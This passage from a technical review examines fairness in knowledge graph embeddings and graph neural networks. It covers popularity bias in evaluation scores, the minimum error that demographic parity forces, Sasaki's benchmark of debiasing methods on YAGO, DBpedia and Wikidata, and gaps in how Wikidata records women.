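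The usual scores, hits@k and MRR, also favour popular entities and relations. *Popularity Agnostic Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Mohamed, Parambath et al., 2020) demonstrates this bias and proposes versions of the scores that correct for it. In the example above, "engineer" has 13 times as many triples as "nurse", so a model can do well on MRR while getting every nurse wrong.

Chuang and colleagues (2022) tested a baseline that used the one-step measure to adjust already trained TransE vectors. On FB15K-237, it lowered overall MRR from 0.1605 to 0.1592. The equal opportunity gap in predictions of people's occupations fell from 0.0181 to 0.0064, but the demographic parity gap fell only from 0.0124 to 0.0119. Because the MRR covers all the relations in the graph and the gaps cover only occupations, these figures don't show whether occupation predictions became less accurate.

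### A lower limit on errors

For yes-or-no predictions, demographic parity makes some error unavoidable when two groups' true rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under parity the groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their true rates. For example, if a is the share of men who are bankers and b is the share of women, a model that labels the same share of each group as bankers has error rates that add up to at least |a − b|.

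1. The model labels a share p of the men as bankers, but the true share is a. It must be wrong about at least |a − p| of the men, because each wrong answer shifts the total by only one person.
2. For the same reason, it must be wrong about at least |b − p| of the women.
3. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |a − p| + |b − p|. This sum can't be smaller than |a − b|, because going from a to b by way of p is never shorter than going directly.

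If 10% of men and 2% of women in a graph are bankers, the errors add up to at least 8 percentage points, whatever the model does:

| Share labelled as bankers | Smallest error, men | Smallest error, women | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 2 points | 12 points |
| 2% | 8 points | 0 points | 8 points |
| 6% | 4 points | 4 points | 8 points |
| 10% | 0 points | 8 points | 8 points |

At least one group must have an error rate of 4% or more. This minimum doesn't depend on group sizes, but the overall error does. If 78% of the people are men, labelling 2% of each group as bankers gives an overall error of at least 6.2%, while labelling 10% gives at least 1.8%. A developer who minimises the overall error would therefore choose 10%, and at least four in five of the women labelled as bankers would not be bankers. Zhao and Gordon point out that the overall error can be small even when the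 error for a minority is large.

The limit applies to demographic parity. A perfect predictor would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds, so those conditions don't force any errors. Approximate parity lowers the limit. If the share of men who get the label is 3 points higher than the share of women, the minimum falls from 8 points to 5. A debiasing method that loses almost no accuracy may have removed very little bias. Fisher and colleagues' method lost no MRR on Wikidata, but a probe could still predict gender from its vectors with 97.9% accuracy.

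For most single occupations, the minimum error under parity is very small. *Quantifying the Gap* (Zhang and Terveen, 2021) counted 5,477,414 people in Wikidata in October 2019, about 22% of them women. These included 6,664 male and 280 female bankers, or roughly 0.156% of the men and 0.023% of the women, which gives a minimum error of about 0.13 percentage points. A useless model that labelled nobody a banker would satisfy parity and be right more than 99.8% of the time.

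### Why the limit doesn't apply directly to rankings

Link prediction returns a ranked list, and the test measures only where a person's real occupation ranks in it. Putting "banker" near the top for someone who isn't a banker therefore matters only if it pushes the right answer down. Suppose a model lists engineer, nurse and banker in that order for everyone. It satisfies parity, and its hits@3 is 1 for people in those three occupations. Parity also ignores order, as Mattos and colleagues objected, so it can't determine the MRR.

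Fully neutral vectors satisfy parity and also make the whole ranking independent of gender. If each person has exactly one occupation, a similar argument gives a weaker limit. Let D be half the sum, over all occupations, of the absolute difference between the shares of men and women who hold each one. The model's error rates for its first answer, one for men and one for women, then add up to at least D. A right answer below first place has a reciprocal rank of at most 0.5, so the two groups' MRRs fall short of 1 by a combined total of at least D/2.

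Among the engineers and nurses above, 99.2% of the men and 37.2% of the women are engineers, so D is 0.62 and the MRR shortfalls must add up to at least 0.31. The neutral model's shortfalls are 0.004 for men and 0.314 for women, which add up to 0.318, just above the minimum. The argument doesn't hold when people have several occupations, as Marie Curie did, because the filtered ranking removes a person's other correct answers, so it depends on more than the vector.

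### Fairness methods on YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata

Sasaki's 2025 benchmark has the broadest measurements of the trade-off between neutrality and accuracy on knowledge graph data. It covered six existing datasets and three new ones made from knowledge graphs. Sasaki tried 96 combinations of eight methods (including an untreated baseline), four types of graph neural network, and three rules for when to stop training, though some ran out of memory or time.

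The task was node classification, in this case predicting a label for each person. Each person's features list their recorded attributes, and the links join relatives and other connected people. Sasaki trained on 60% of the people, chose settings using another 20%, tested on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over five different splits. The last three columns below are calculated from the published counts of people whose group and label are both known.

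| Graph | People | Links | Label to predict | True share with the label | Minimum sum of errors under parity | Accuracy of always giving the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 127,752 | 349,942 | Politics or academia, not arts | Western 48.6%, non-Western 46.5% | 2.1 points | 51.9% |
| DBpedia | 152,035 | 426,851 | Politics or academia, not arts | Western 67.1%, non-Western 54.6% | 12.5 points | 61.1% |
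| Wikidata | 1,108,347 | 4,857,725 | Politician | Men 77.0%, women 21.3% | 55.7 points | 66.8% |

Only 85,725 people in the Wikidata graph had both a gender and a label. Politicians are far rarer in Wikidata as a whole, so these shares apply only to the sample.

Three of the five methods in the next table change how the network is trained. FairGNN uses an adversary, NIFTY alters features and links and penalizes the network when its output changes, and FairSIN tries to neutralize the sensitive information. The other two change the data before training. Undersampling removes some people, and FairDrop removes links that lead to biased predictions. The results are for GCN, a standard graph neural network, with training stopped at the best accuracy. Accuracy is in percent and the parity gap is in percentage points.

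| Method | YAGO, accuracy | YAGO, gap | DBpedia, accuracy | DBpedia, gap | Wikidata, accuracy | Wikidata, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 69.9 | 24.4 | 54.9 | 10.0 | 67.1 | 2.0 |
| FairGNN | 66.5 | 18.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 66.5 | 0.2 |
| NIFTY | 71.3 | 23.1 | 59.1 | 14.7 | 67.8 | 5.4 |
| FairSIN | 71.1 | 22.1 | 60.0 | 18.0 | 73.0 | 21.1 |
| Undersampling | 69.5 | 23.6 | 56.7 | 11.9 | 72.2 | 19.5 |
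| FairDrop | 61.6 | 12.5 | 56.0 | 7.1 | 66.7 | 2.0 |

Sasaki concludes that changing the data often improves fairness, while changing the training improves accuracy, often at the expense of fairness. FairDrop fits this pattern on YAGO, where it halved the gap and lowered accuracy by 8 points. But undersampling, which also changes the data, left the YAGO gap almost unchanged and made the Wikidata gap nearly ten times as large. FairGNN, which changes the training, reduced the gap on two of the three graphs. Sasaki's conclusion therefore rests mainly on FairDrop. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) also found that methods that change the data struggled to reach very small gaps on US census data.

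#### Networks that learned little

Comparing the two tables shows that many of these networks barely learned the task. On DBpedia, every method was less accurate than always predicting the more common label. On Wikidata, the untreated network, FairGNN and FairDrop were all within half a point of that baseline. Their small parity gaps probably mean they labelled nearly everyone a politician. A rule that labelled every man a politician and every woman a non-politician would have been right for 77.3% of the people, more than any method in the table, but with a parity gap of 100 points.

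The loss of accuracy that parity requires can't explain these results either. On YAGO the true rates differ by only 2 points, although the untreated network's predicted rates differed by 24. Parity therefore requires almost no loss of accuracy there, so FairDrop's loss comes from the method. Parity requires a larger loss on Wikidata, but because only 18% of the labelled people are women, a model could satisfy parity exactly and still be right for 89.8% of people, far above any accuracy in the table.

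Sasaki's main evidence for a trade-off is that more accurate combinations had larger parity gaps. The correlation was 0.88 on YAGO, 0.84 on DBpedia and 0.67 on Wikidata, but between −0.33 and 0.38 on the six other datasets. A network that gives everyone the same label has low accuracy and no gap, so mixing trained and barely trained networks would produce a similar correlation without any debiasing.

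On the knowledge graphs, the stopping rule accounted for 47% of the variation in the parity gap, the debiasing method for 49% and the type of network for 4%. Without any debiasing, switching to another network and a stopping rule that rewards fairness cut the parity gap on YAGO from 24.4 to 7.3 points, but accuracy also fell from 69.9% to 58.9%. A change of stopping rule can therefore look like successful debiasing. The same risk applies to embedding studies that compare models after a single training run.

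The size of these losses is weak evidence about link prediction, because Sasaki's networks chose between two labels, while a link predictor ranks thousands of occupations and has to predict other relations with the same vectors. Sasaki lists the restriction to binary labels as a limitation. Chuang and colleagues noted that the two gap measures were designed for classification. To use them for link prediction, they treated each occupation in turn as the right answer and averaged the gaps, so an occupation with few people counts as much as a common one.

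### When the graph itself is wrong

These tests score predictions against the graph, which may leave out more facts about women than about men. Suppose 10% of men and 5% of women are bankers, but the graph records only 2% of the women as bankers. If a model must predict "banker" at the same rate for men and women, its error rates for the two groups add up to at least 8 points when scored against the graph, but the minimum is 5 points when scored against the truth. That second minimum would be zero if equal shares of men and women were bankers. With such gaps in the graph, part of the apparent loss of accuracy from neutrality would come from marking correct predictions as wrong.

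*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses in theory the case where training data misrepresent one group, either by leaving out some of its members or by containing wrong labels, while the data on the other group are sound. Requiring fairness can then lead the learner to a classifier that is more accurate on the true population. This depends on the type of bias, so a fairness requirement may not improve accuracy on every skewed dataset.

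Defrance and colleagues trained models on people's guesses about how 856 school students would do, then scored the predictions against both the guesses and the students' actual results. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results. The study used one small dataset with 20 features per student, and Defrance and colleagues accept that the actual results probably contain some bias too.

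The evidence that Wikidata is missing more facts about women than about men is mixed. Zhang and Terveen compared Wikidata's entries for US chemists, computer scientists, economists, psychologists and sociologists born since 1950 with lists of award winners from their professional societies. Women's share of the entries was close to their share of the awards, though both were below their share of the profession. Wikidata included male and female award winners at similar rates. Women's entries averaged 18.35 facts and men's 19.74, a small but statistically significant difference. Automatic quality scores were almost the same, at 2.11 out of 4 for women's entries and 2.13 for men's.

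Zhang and Terveen counted only entries that listed an occupation, gender, date of birth and citizenship, which excluded 54% of the people in Wikidata. The study therefore can't show whether women's occupations are missing more often than men's. It does show that much of the gender imbalance comes from which people have entries. American football players, for example, were among the most common occupations in the sample, and 99.83% of them were men. Link prediction can't correct that, because it adds facts only about people who are already in the graph. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a systematic review of content gaps in Wikidata, offers a typology and framework for describing what is missing, which could help researchers distinguish missing people from missing facts.

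None of the debiasing studies described above tested its embeddings against corrected facts. Radstok and colleagues balanced their graphs in 2021 but reported only the shares of men and women among the predictions. A knowledge graph version of the school experiment would train embeddings on Wikidata as it stands and test them on occupations checked against outside sources, for equal numbers of men and women. The award lists could supply some of those people. Zhang and Terveen sometimes found an entry with a winner's name but too few other facts to tell whether it was the same person. Those sparse entries most need an occupation prediction, but random held-back triples can't test that prediction because the graph has no occupation to hold back.
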